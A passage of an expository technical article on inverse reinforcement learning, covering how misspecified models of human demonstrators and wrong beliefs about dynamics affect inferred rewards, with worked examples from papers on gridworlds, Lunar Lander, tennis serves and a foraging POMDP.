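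Training a reward to agree with rankings doesn't remove this uncertainty. Muslimani and colleagues also developed Soft-TAC, which replaces TAC's count of correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs with a smooth function that an algorithm can optimise. In the limit where this function matches TAC, all rewards that order every training pair correctly score equally well. They trained ten rewards for the spacecraft on the same 148 human comparisons. The agents landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time on average, but the standard error of 12 points implies a standard deviation of about 38 points between rewards. Some of that variation may come from the policy training, but the comparisons didn't guarantee a reward that worked.

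The most direct remedy is to train an agent on the learned reward, add its trajectories to the sample and recalculate the scores. This requires much of the computation that TAC is meant to avoid, and a short training run may not be enough, because the robots that ended up running on the spot performed well at first.

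## Biased demonstrators: how policy error carries over into reward error

A learned reward can be wrong because the observer has the wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses. People are short-sighted and misjudge risks, but most IRL methods treat them as softmax agents. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that observers generally can't infer both the reward and the right model of the demonstrator from the same behaviour, so a method must either assume a model or learn one from additional data.

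No model of a human demonstrator will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether the inferred reward is close to the true one in L2 distance when the assumed model is close to the person's true policy in KL divergence.

### Measuring the two errors

A model of a demonstrator maps reward parameters θ to a policy. The parameters may be a single number, such as the robot's charger reward, or a list of weights. The demonstrator follows the true model π\*, while the observer assumes the model π̃ and picks the estimate θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most likely under π̃.

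Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model in two ways:

- The worst-case policy divergence is the largest value of KL(π\* ‖ π̃) in any state and for any reward parameters.
- The weighted policy divergence uses only the true parameters θ\* and averages KL(π\* ‖ π̃) over the states the person visits.

A low worst-case divergence means the model is accurate everywhere, so a large reward error despite it is a strong negative result. The weighted divergence is never larger than the worst-case divergence, so an upper bound on reward error based on the weighted divergence is a strong positive result.

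The robot that overestimates the bridge's risk crosses 62 per cent of the time instead of 69, which gives a KL divergence of 0.010 between the two policies at the bank. An observer who assumes the robot's beliefs are correct infers a charger reward of 0.625 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.14.

They measure reward error by the parameters rather than by regret because a learned reward is usually meant for use in an environment that nobody has specified yet. Some environments turn a tiny disagreement between rewards into a large loss, so regret can't be bounded without knowing the environment. They acknowledge that a small change in parameters may produce a large change in the reward itself, and suggest measures such as EPIC for future work.

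### A bias confined to the recorded actions

The negative result is easiest to see in the paper's example, where the demonstrator chooses any number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ). Small numbers give the highest reward if θ is near 0, and large numbers do if θ is near 1. The observer assumes a softmax agent with β = 1. The demonstrator is such an agent, except that when θ is below 0.001, numbers in one tiny interval are a billion times as likely as the softmax model predicts.

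Suppose the interval is 10⁻¹² wide and centred on 0.99, and the observer sees one choice, 0.99. (Hong and colleagues use a choice of exactly 1, but at 1 the formula gives the same reward for every θ below 1.) A softmax agent is about 2.7 times as likely to make this choice if θ is near 1 as if it is near 0, so the observer infers a θ near 1. The actual demonstrator is hundreds of millions of times as likely to make it if θ is near 0, so the estimate is wrong by almost the whole range of θ.

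The KL divergence is only 0.012, because the demonstrator picks a number in the interval about once in 1,700 choices. Making the interval ten times narrower cuts the divergence to about 0.001 but leaves the estimate just as wrong.

Their theorem generalises this to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions. The squared reward error can exceed half its largest possible value for some demonstrator within any bound on worst-case divergence, however small.

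The theorem also requires each recorded action to be the demonstrator's most likely one under the true reward. When actions are continuous, this doesn't guarantee typical data. The number 0.99 has the highest probability density, but the demonstrator almost never picks a number very close to it. Over thousands of choices, the quirk would barely affect the estimate.

Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the observer happens to record. The construction also requires continuous actions. With a finite set of actions, a KL divergence of 0.012 can change any action's probability by at most about 0.08.

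### When a small policy error guarantees a small reward error

The positive theorem limits the expected squared error:

E[L2(θ̃, θ\*)²] ≤ (2/c) × weighted policy divergence.

It needs two assumptions. The first is identifiability, meaning that exactly one θ fits the data best. This excludes a reward table whose entries can each take any value, because potential shaping would then give many equally good fits. Hong and colleagues assume identifiability to separate the effect of a wrong model from the effect of having several best fits.

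The second is strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. This rules out sudden jumps like the quirk above, and flat curves, where θ has no effect on what the person does. It also rules out actions that become less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. In a 3 × 3 grid that the paper describes, for example, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

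Taken literally, the condition that no curve is flat excludes many environments. In the shed, for example, the robot's two actions are equally likely whatever the charger's reward is, so c is zero. The condition can be relaxed, because the argument holds as long as the curves bend on average over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, that argument is short. Let D(θ) be the average divergence between the person's actual policy and the observer's model with parameters θ. The estimate θ̃ is the value that minimises D. If D bends upwards at a rate of at least c, it must rise by at least (c/2) × L2(θ̃, θ\*)² between θ̃ and θ\*. Since D is never negative, D(θ\*) is at least that large, and D(θ\*) is the weighted policy divergence. This version requires log-concavity only of the observer's model, not of the person. (The published proof takes a different route, and its last step treats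 an average as a KL divergence although the actions come from a different policy than that would require.)

Suppose the observer knows that the charger's reward lies between 0 and 2. If we count only the robot's choice on the bank, c is 0.089 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.23, compared with an actual error of 0.14. If the reward could be anything from 0 to 10, the limit rises to 96, more than the largest possible error. This is because c is close to zero: a robot with a charger reward near 10 crosses almost every time, so its behaviour hardly changes with the reward.

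The theorem bounds the squared error, so the bound on the L2 distance shrinks with the square root of the KL divergence. Halving that bound requires a model with a quarter of the KL divergence.

Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that two particular biases can cause. For false beliefs about transitions, the weighted divergence is at most

2k R Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where k is the number of actions, R the largest reward, and Δ the largest total difference between believed and true probabilities for any state and action. For short-sightedness, where the person discounts by γ\* and the observer assumes γ̃, it is at most

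2k R |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)].

Both bounds go to zero as the bias does, but they are far too loose to use as estimates. For the robot that mistrusts the bridge, the first bound is 9.6, nearly a thousand times the actual value of 0.010.

### Gridworlds, Lunar Lander and ten people

The experiments test whether the first theorem or the second better describes the effect of natural biases. In the gridworlds, an agent on an 8 × 4 grid tries to reach a goal worth 3 while avoiding lava. It can instead stop at a nearer waypoint, which earns 1 for every remaining step. Each move has a 30 per cent chance of taking the agent in a direction it didn't choose. The observer knows everything except the value of the goal, which it estimates by choosing among 64 values between 1 and 4.

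One kind of demonstrator underestimates the chance of slipping and so heads for the goal even where the waypoint is safer. Another is short-sighted and prefers the waypoint. In all three layouts, the reward error rose smoothly with the weighted divergence and was small whenever the divergence was small. The same error in beliefs produced a larger reward error in one layout than in the others, but it also caused a larger divergence there. The divergence therefore predicted reward error better than the size of the bias did.

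In the game Lunar Lander, the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. Here the unknown parameter is the pad's horizontal position. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways or had only partly learned the game. This version has continuous actions, so the negative theorem applies, but no sudden failure like the one it describes appeared.

For the last test, ten people played a version with a few discrete actions, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. This imitation policy tended to crash before it had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models that mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal one. Both errors shrank as the model became more like the imitation policy.

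These results are encouraging but limited evidence about people. The mixtures move directly towards the true policy, so mixing in more of it can never raise the KL divergence, whereas a psychologist's improved model would probably be better in some situations and worse in others. Every experiment also had only one unknown number, which clearly affected behaviour, so the conditions of the positive theorem were close to holding by design.

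Earlier work found worse results for large biases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated several biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, such as the discount factor or the believed transitions. An observer that treated these demonstrators as softmax agents could end up with a less accurate idea of the reward than it had before seeing any behaviour. In one gridworld, a demonstrator who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby small reward because the larger one is beyond its planning horizon. The observer wrongly concludes that the two are worth almost the same.

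That is consistent with the positive theorem, which allows a large reward error when the divergence is large. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed softmax choice.

### Near-zero KL and a badly recovered reward

A result in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) looks harder to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' paper from the same year. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied whether an observer can make up for a person's biases by adjusting the inverse temperature β. The observer fits β to the person's behaviour under a few rewards it already knows, then uses the fitted β to infer an unknown reward.

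The simulated person moves around a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles, and the reward has four numbers, one per colour. Fitting β usually helped. For a person who was both short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of the bias. Fitting β made no difference for an optimist, who overestimates the chance of good outcomes.

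The softmax model fitted the behaviour of a very short-sighted person (γ = 0.1) almost perfectly, with a KL divergence near zero, and nearly the same β worked for every reward. Yet an observer who assumed this model recovered the reward less well than one who knew about the short-sightedness.

Ghosal and colleagues explain that the divergence was near zero for all the candidate rewards, so the observer could explain the behaviour equally well with any of them. Strong optimism also kept the observer from identifying the true reward, because every candidate fitted about equally badly. Recovering the reward depends on how much worse the wrong candidates fit than the right one.

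For example, if the robot uses a discount factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the charger is barely worth planning for, and the robot crosses 52.2 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 can match this behaviour exactly with β = 0.11, and the same β works for any charger reward. But the robot would still cross 47.8 per cent of the time if the charger gave a penalty of 1 instead of a reward. The KL divergence between the two cases is only 0.004, so the observer would typically need about 760 crossing decisions to favour the correct case by 20 to 1.

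The two papers don't conflict. Hong and colleagues compare the person's policy with the model's prediction for the true reward, where a low value is good because it means the model predicts the person well. Ghosal and colleagues also compare it with the model's predictions for wrong rewards, where a low value is bad because the person's behavior then fits those rewards too. Short-sightedness makes the theorem's c tiny. For the short-sighted robot and charger rewards between −1 and 1, 2/c is about 1,000, so a KL divergence of 0.001 is compatible with a squared error of 1.

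To judge a KL divergence, a researcher needs to know how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this dependence to decide which environment to observe next. They calculate it from the curvature of the agent's optimal value with respect to the reward parameters. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the parts of the reward where the curvature is large, but no number is enough where it is zero. Their method first tries every available environment in turn, then picks the one expected to reveal most about what is still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

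Ghosal and colleagues also found that when the observer assumed too low a β, the squared (L2) error in the reward rose but regret hardly changed. They suggest that the estimates differed from the truth by a constant. Another possible reason is that a low β makes the observer less certain, and averaging over many candidate reward vectors of equal length then gives a shorter vector, whose length doesn't affect what an optimal agent does.

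Overestimating β was much more harmful than underestimating it, because it leads the observer to treat the person's mistakes as evidence about what they want. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise researchers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side.

### How far behaviour may depart from the model

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using L2 distance, assuming a unique reward, and relying on log-concavity without establishing when it holds. They instead ask which departures from the assumed model preserve the important features of the reward.

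How much error in the assumed model of the demonstrator is tolerable depends on what the observer needs. If the observer assumes an agent that applies softmax to ordinary optimal values, and only wants a reward with the right optimal policies, the demonstrator may behave in any way that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most likely. If the observer wants the right ranking of all policies, the model tolerates only a wrong value of the softmax parameter β, though the true β may differ from one reward to another. If the observer assumes an agent that follows the soft Bellman equation, a wrong β is again the only error that preserves the full ranking. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error by either standard.

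In the three-action problem with true rewards (1, 0, −1), a person might take the actions 50, 10 and 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the third is a habit. An observer who assumes softmax choice correctly infers that the first action is best but ranks the third above the second, an error that does no harm until the first action becomes unavailable.

*Supervised Reward Inference* summarises an earlier version of this work as showing that a wrong behaviour model "almost always produces incorrect reward functions". That summary is fair if a correct reward function must rank all policies correctly, but too strong if it only has to give the right optimal policy.

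Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model is safe against small changes in policy when the distance between rewards is measured with STARC. A model is safe in this sense only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. For example, the robot crosses 50.2 per cent of the time with a charger reward of 0.01 and 49.8 per cent with a penalty of 0.01. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.00003, but the rewards are as far apart as STARC allows.

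Mistaking one of these rewards for the other is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure, so both results can be true. Skalse and Abate note that their proof only shows a problem for rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. Setting a minimum size for the reward would be a natural way to exclude them.

The disagreement about wrong transitions and discount factors comes instead from how much freedom the observer has in choosing rewards. Hong and colleagues' limits imply that a small mistake about either causes a small reward error, whereas Skalse and Abate's result allows a very large one. An observer who thinks the bridge holds 81 per cent of the time instead of 80 can infer a reward that favours walking only if it can set separate rewards for successful and failed crossings. If only the charger's reward is unknown, the same mistake gives an estimate of 0.988 instead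 of 1.

Restricting the reward to a few parameters provides much of the protection in Hong and colleagues' results. This restriction is also an assumption about the person, and Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the case where that assumption is wrong.

### A stability gap for several agents

When several agents interact, a biased model is even harder to avoid, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use KL divergence to allow for some departure from the model. In their games, an agent cares about its own reward plus the others' average reward multiplied by an altruism level, which is negative for agents who like to do harm. The observer must infer both the agents' own rewards and their altruism levels.

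For any candidate set of rewards, they compute each agent's soft response, which is the softmax policy based on its Q values given how everyone currently behaves. The policy stability gap is

max over agents i of Σₛ KL(πᵢ(· | s) ‖ soft response of i in s).

A gap of zero means every agent is making softmax choices in response to the others. The method first estimates the agents' policies from their behaviour. It then multiplies the prior probability of each candidate by exp(−κ × gap), where κ sets how strictly the observer expects agents to follow the softmax rule.

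Unlike the weighted policy divergence, the gap doesn't require the true reward, so an observer can use it for inference as well as testing. It also weights all states equally, including those the agents rarely visit.

In the example of the robot that mistrusts the bridge, an observer with correct beliefs calculates a gap of zero for a charger reward of 0.625 and a gap of 0.010 for the true reward of 1. With this tolerance, κ = 100 and equal priors, the true reward keeps about a third as much weight as the wrong one, so the observer prefers the wrong reward but doesn't rule out the true one.

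Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the method on random games and on a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work at a time. Selfish or slightly antisocial chefs gave the kitchen demonstrations. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards, varied its altruism across the whole range, and compared it with a partner that knew the true rewards.

| Method | Error in chefs' own rewards | Policy error (mean KL) | Error in the other chef's value |
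|---|---|---|---|
| Stability gap, three pairs of chefs observed | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Stability gap, one pair observed | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, a rival reward-learning method | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the demonstrations | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

Observing the chefs in different pairs made the largest difference because a wrong reward may explain one pair's behaviour but not another's. Observing the robot on two bridges helps for the same reason. However, the experiments don't show how well the method handles biased agents, because all the demonstrations came from agents that followed the softmax rule exactly, with only β unknown.

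Among the bottom three methods, the lower the policy error, the worse the other chef fares. Copying has the lowest KL divergence of the three and the worst effect on the other chef. A copied policy stays close to ordinary kitchen behaviour, but it can't become more helpful when the researchers raise its altruism setting.

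## Beliefs about how actions work, recovered in a grid world and Lunar Lander

Suppose a simulated agent can pull a lever or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent believes the lever works 80 per cent of the time and gets a reward of 1 when the lever works, so pulling is worth 0.8. A second agent believes the lever works 40 per cent of the time but gets a reward of 2, so pulling is also worth 0.8. With β = 1, both pull the lever 69 per cent of the time.

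If the first agent is the ground truth and an observer infers the second, the KL divergence between their policies is 0, but the L2 error in the two parameters is √(0.4² + 1²), or about 1.08. Watching for longer doesn't help the observer tell the two agents apart, because every belief and reward whose product is 0.8 leads to the same behaviour.

The error matters once the beliefs change. If someone tells both agents that the lever always works, the first pulls it 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent. An observer who can't tell the agents apart can still narrow the prediction. No belief can exceed 100 per cent, so the reward must be at least 0.8, and an agent that believes the lever always works will pull it at least 69 per cent of the time. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies such predictions, which give the set of actions an agent might take when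 its behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world.

An observer who knows the reward is 1 can read the belief directly from the log-odds of pulling, which are 0.8. But an observer who wrongly thinks the reward is 2 will infer a belief of 0.4, which fits the behaviour just as well.

### Scoring an estimated belief

Suppose the observer knows the reward is 1 but estimates the first agent's belief as 0.6 instead of 0.8. Next-state accuracy, one possible score, checks whether the estimate and the true belief predict the same outcome. Both put the probability that the lever works above 0.5, so the accuracy is 100 per cent. The L2 error is 0.2, and the KL divergence between the believed outcomes, with the true belief first, is 0.092.

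The KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.004, so an observer would typically need about 680 choices to favour the right belief by 20 to 1. Raising the reward to 3 would cut that number to about 185, because the belief then has a larger effect on behaviour. An experimenter who controls the reward can therefore make beliefs easier to measure.

### Fitting beliefs to tasks with known rewards

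In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) start from the idea that someone who plays a game badly may be playing well given what they believe about how it works. They first estimate what a person believes each action does by observing the person on tasks with known rewards. They can then use those estimated beliefs to infer the person's goals on other tasks.

The method searches for one set of believed transitions T, shared by all the tasks, and a separate Q function for each task i. It minimises

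−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)², where δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)].

The first sum runs over the recorded actions and is small when the softmax policy makes them likely. The second sum penalises Q values that don't follow from the believed transitions and the known rewards under the soft Bellman equation, and ρ sets the penalty's strength. In the lever example, the first sum pushes the Q value of pulling towards 0.8. With a reward of 1, the penalty is then zero only if the believed chance of success is also 0.8.

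The fit doesn't use the states the actions led to, because those show how the world works rather than what the person expected. If there are too many states to check, the method applies the penalty to a random sample of them and assumes the person expects a single next state for each action.

### Why one task isn't enough

Reddy and colleagues warn that with only one navigation task, the method may infer that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Taken literally, this belief would make all actions equally good, so a softmax agent would choose at random. A belief that only the person's usual action in each square leads to the target would fit better. Either way, the estimate shows little about how the person thinks the controls work.

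Adding tasks with other targets helps because the same beliefs must explain the person's actions in all of them. If the person presses the same button in the same square to reach two different targets, believing that the button leads straight to the first target would make it a strange choice for reaching the second.

Reddy and colleagues also try a restriction called the action intent prior:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b p_real(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a).

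Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that a person who takes action a expects it to do what action b really does. The person may confuse the controls but can't expect a result that no real action produces. For the robot on the river bank, this allows a belief that the bridge holds half the time but not 90 per cent of the time, because no real action gets the robot to the charger more than 80 per cent of the time.

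The restriction greatly reduces the number of unknowns. On a grid with 49 squares and four actions, unrestricted beliefs have 4 × 48 = 192 free numbers per square, and the policy for each task supplies only three. Even 49 tasks supply only 147, although requiring probabilities to lie between 0 and 1 rules out many alternatives. The action intent prior leaves 12 free numbers per square, which four tasks could in principle determine.

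### Scrambled controls and missing inertia

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid where any of the 49 squares could be the target. One simulated user misunderstood the controls in the same way on every square, for example believing that the left button moved down, while another's misunderstanding varied by square. Each user acted almost optimally according to its own beliefs and gave 1,000 demonstrations per task. Next-state accuracy suits this test because the users expected each action to have one definite result.

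Accuracy rose with the number of tasks for both users and was much higher for the user whose mix-up was the same in every square. The action intent prior improved accuracy in some tests with that user, but its effect was inconsistent when the mix-up varied between squares.

The test favours the action intent prior because both users expected only moves that some real action makes. A random guess among the four real moves would be right about a quarter of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for a guess among 49 squares. Some of the prior's benefit when there are few tasks may therefore come from having fewer wrong answers to choose from. The test would have been harder with a user who expected to walk through the left wall and reappear on the right, since the prior excludes that belief.

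In a second test, the user moved a point to a target on a plane. The controls changed the point's acceleration, but the user believed they changed its velocity and that there was no inertia, so the point tended to overshoot the target or leave the area. Eight numbers described the believed motion, and six of them differed from the real values by 1, so an observer who assumed the user's beliefs were correct would have an L2 error of √6, or about 2.45. With 49 tasks, the method recovered the user's beliefs correctly.

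When recovery is imperfect, the L2 error can be a poor measure of the error in predicted motion. Each control press has a size of 0.01, so an error of 0.1 in its believed effect on position shifts the predicted position by 0.001. The same error in the believed effect of velocity shifts the predicted position by 0.01 when the point is moving at 0.1 per step.

### Using the recovered beliefs to infer rewards

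Reddy and colleagues then used the grid to test whether more accurate estimates of a user's beliefs lead to better reward estimates. A standard IRL method would infer that a user who presses left, believing it means down, wants to go left. They optimised a new policy for the inferred reward and measured the true reward it earned, which ranks the reward estimates in the same order as regret.

Standard IRL failed to infer useful rewards from these demonstrations, while IRL with the recovered beliefs succeeded. A third method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the recovered beliefs. It was a variant of a method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). That paper pointed out that an agent's beliefs may differ from reality, but according to Reddy and colleagues, its algorithm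 and experiments assumed that the two were the same.

The comparison shows the value of the extra tasks as much as the value of the algorithm. If all the demonstrations come from tasks with unknown rewards, the observer faces the same ambiguity as in the lever example and needs other information to resolve it.

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) supply that information as a prior on how accurate the agent's beliefs are. If the lever really works 80 per cent of the time, such a prior favours the agent with a belief of 0.8 and a reward of 1. If it really works 40 per cent of the time, the prior favours the other agent. The two agents behave the same way in both cases, so only the prior distinguishes them.

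Wei and colleagues found that the estimated policy was more robust when the prior assumed the agent's beliefs were highly accurate. Their algorithms beat earlier methods on simulated robots, but this doesn't show that the estimated beliefs were right. For several interacting agents, *MA-UITD* (2026) estimates beliefs from behaviour and then infers rewards given those beliefs, but leaves joint inference to future work.

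### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, with the landing site in one of nine places. They described each player's beliefs as a probability distribution over 100 random versions of the game's physics. Game speed affected the results most, so they also searched over speed alone. They inferred that players expected a slower game than the real one, which is consistent with players crashing as if they underestimated gravity.

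The researchers then used the inferred beliefs to assist the players. When a player pressed a key, the program predicted where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would bring it closest to that state. The paper defines "closest" as the smallest KL divergence between the expected and real next states. But the game has no randomness, so this divergence would be infinite unless the two states matched exactly, and in practice the program needs to tolerate some mismatch.

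Everyone played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. With assistance, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

Nobody knows what the players believed, so we can't calculate a belief error as in the grid test. The slower game explains the players' actions better than the real game does, but they may not have believed the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may understand the real physics but plan with a simpler version because planning is hard. Slow reactions might also make players act as if they believed the game was slower.

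The player's reward is uncertain too. The fit uses the game's own reward, which penalises speed and tilt as well as crashing. A player who doesn't mind flying fast may look like one who expects the spacecraft to move slowly, the same trade-off as in the lever example.

Better assistance is stronger evidence than a better fit, because a badly wrong model of the player's intentions would send the spacecraft to the wrong place. But assistance also cut the average speed by 30 per cent, and a slower spacecraft is probably easier to land. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare this assistance with a program that slowed the spacecraft just as much without using the inferred beliefs.

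### Choices between partial trajectories

Researchers can also ask people to compare short trajectories instead of watching people act. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a trajectory by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward collected along the way plus the value V the person assigns to the final state. The probability of choosing one trajectory over another is given by a softmax over their scores.

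This separates goals from beliefs because the person's expectations about what happens next affect only V. If two trajectories end in the same state, their V terms cancel and the choice depends on the rewards alone. A rival model, cumulative advantage, scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one and assumes the person judges this correctly. If someone wrongly thinks the left edge of a grid wraps around to a treasure on the right, an observer using that model infers that the person wants to be at the left edge.

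Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so gave the other corners a high value. The method recovered the same reward from both, with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 after about 15,000 choices. The researchers rescaled each estimate to run from 0 to 1 before computing the error, so differences in shift and scale don't affect the error. For comparison, an estimate that put the whole reward on a wrong square would have an error of 0.28.

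Making 15,000 choices at five seconds each would take a real person about 21 hours. The researchers made the task harder by excluding pairs that ended in the same square. Using only pairs with the same final state sped up learning, especially when V was large, but those choices provide no information about V.

Even when the method recovers V, it doesn't recover the believed transitions, because V also depends on the reward and on how the person expects the robot to act. The supporting theory assumes that a short trajectory has no permanent effect on what the person expects in the long run. The robot on the river bank breaks this assumption because it can never leave the shed.

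The method also works if people ignore the future completely, because V is then zero everywhere. If they choose by cumulative advantage, the method gives a suitable reward only when their beliefs are correct.

### Tennis serves

Rawat and Rust cite *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), which infers what players such as Rafael Nadal and Roger Federer believe about their serves. It assumes that a server wants only to win the service game.

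A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. For each direction, the model uses the server's beliefs about the chance that the serve lands in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. These chances can depend on the side of the court, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether the previous first serve to that side went in the same direction. The researchers fitted three versions, in which the server tries to win the serve, the point or the whole game.

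The table compares the share of games each server won with the chance of winning that the recovered beliefs imply.

| Server and receiver | Games won | Beliefs if trying to win the serve | Beliefs if trying to win the point | Beliefs if trying to win the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 64.1% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 75.9% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9% | 84.6% | 85.0% | 79.7% |
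| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 58.4% |

Nadal's inferred beliefs about serving to Federer were far too pessimistic if he was trying to win the whole game, but close to reality if he was trying to win each point. So the inferred beliefs depend heavily on how far ahead the researcher assumes the player is looking, even though everyone agrees that players want to win.

The pessimism arises because servers vary their direction and the model allows very little randomness in their choices. The model can explain the variation only if the server thinks that all directions are about equally good, but the results of the serves suggest that they aren't. The same probabilities also have to explain those results, so the fit is a compromise between explaining the choices and explaining the results. The recovered beliefs therefore depend on both, and the results probably bring them closer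 to reality.

On a measure that balances fit against the number of parameters, the point version was best for four of the ten pairs of players, the serve version for three and the game version for one. For the other two pairs, the best was a flexible description of the serves that assumed no goal.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers choose badly mainly because of wrong beliefs rather than poor planning. They estimate that the best choice of directions would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 92 per cent if Djokovic didn't adapt.

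But Djokovic would eventually adapt, and a server may vary direction to stay unpredictable in later games. The assumed reward leaves out this motive, so the model would treat such a server as believing that all directions are equally good. Telling servers their real success rates could help distinguish the two explanations. A server with wrong beliefs should then favour the better directions, while one who already knew the rates and wanted to stay unpredictable should change little.

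## Hidden-state beliefs recovered from a foraging agent

A belief about how a lever works can stay the same for a whole experiment. But if an agent can't see part of its world, such as whether a closed box contains food, it also needs a belief about the current state, and that belief changes from moment to moment. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations o that depend on a hidden state s. Its belief b(s) is the probability it gives to each hidden state, and it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

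b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum carries the old belief forward one step using the believed transitions. The first factor then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent's policy π(a | b) depends on this belief instead of the true state.

An observer therefore has to estimate both the fixed parameters that govern the agent's belief updates and the belief itself at each moment. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) presents a method that does both. Like Reddy and colleagues' method, it assumes that the agent acts sensibly given its beliefs.

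### Two boxes that may contain food

The test used a simulated animal that moves between two food boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The animal knows how the task works but assumes the wrong values for its parameters.

| | Real value | Agent's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1: chance per step that food appears | 0.15 | 0.20 |
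| Box 1: chance per step that food disappears | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Box 2: chance per step that food appears | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Box 2: chance per step that food disappears | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| First colour parameter | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Second colour parameter | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Opening a box empties it, so the agent's belief that it contains food drops to 0. If the agent then sees no colours, it at first overestimates the chance of food in box 1. Its belief rises to 0.20 after one step and 0.55 after five, when the correct values are 0.15 and 0.50. It later underestimates the chance, as its belief levels off at 0.67 instead of 0.75.

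The agent also trusts the colours too much. The five colours are like four dots, of which zero to four are red. Each dot is red 40 per cent of the time if the box is empty and 60 per cent if it contains food. Four red dots should then multiply the odds of food by 5.1, but the agent multiplies them by 6.1.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing the button that opens a box, −0.2 for each of the two steps between the boxes, and 0.2 for resting at the halfway point. It follows a softmax policy with a temperature of 0.2 (an inverse temperature β of 5). If it considered only the next reward, pressing would be better than doing nothing whenever its belief that the box contained food was above 0.3. At a belief of 0.4, it would choose pressing over doing nothing 62 per cent of the time.

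### Estimating beliefs and parameters together

The observer sees the colours, the food the agent gets, its location and its actions over 5,000 time points. Wu and colleagues estimate the rest by expectation-maximisation, which repeats two steps:

1. Using the current guess at the parameters, calculate how probable each possible belief is at each time point, given the whole record.
2. Adjust the parameters so that the recorded actions and the changes in belief become more likely, averaged over those possible beliefs.

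The likelihood of the recorded data never decreases from one iteration to the next, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum.

To keep the calculation manageable, the model divides each belief into a limited number of levels and lets it drift randomly between neighbouring levels. Because of this drift, an observer who knows the parameters and sees everything the agent sees can infer only a probability distribution over the agent's beliefs, which could otherwise be calculated exactly.

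### Errors that cancel

Wu and colleagues compare the true and estimated parameters in a chart for one typical data set, without giving an overall error. The estimates were close but not exact. They describe food appearing too often and disappearing too rarely in both boxes, with a higher cost of pressing making up for the difference. (This must refer to the estimates, because the agent itself assumed that food disappears more often than it does.)

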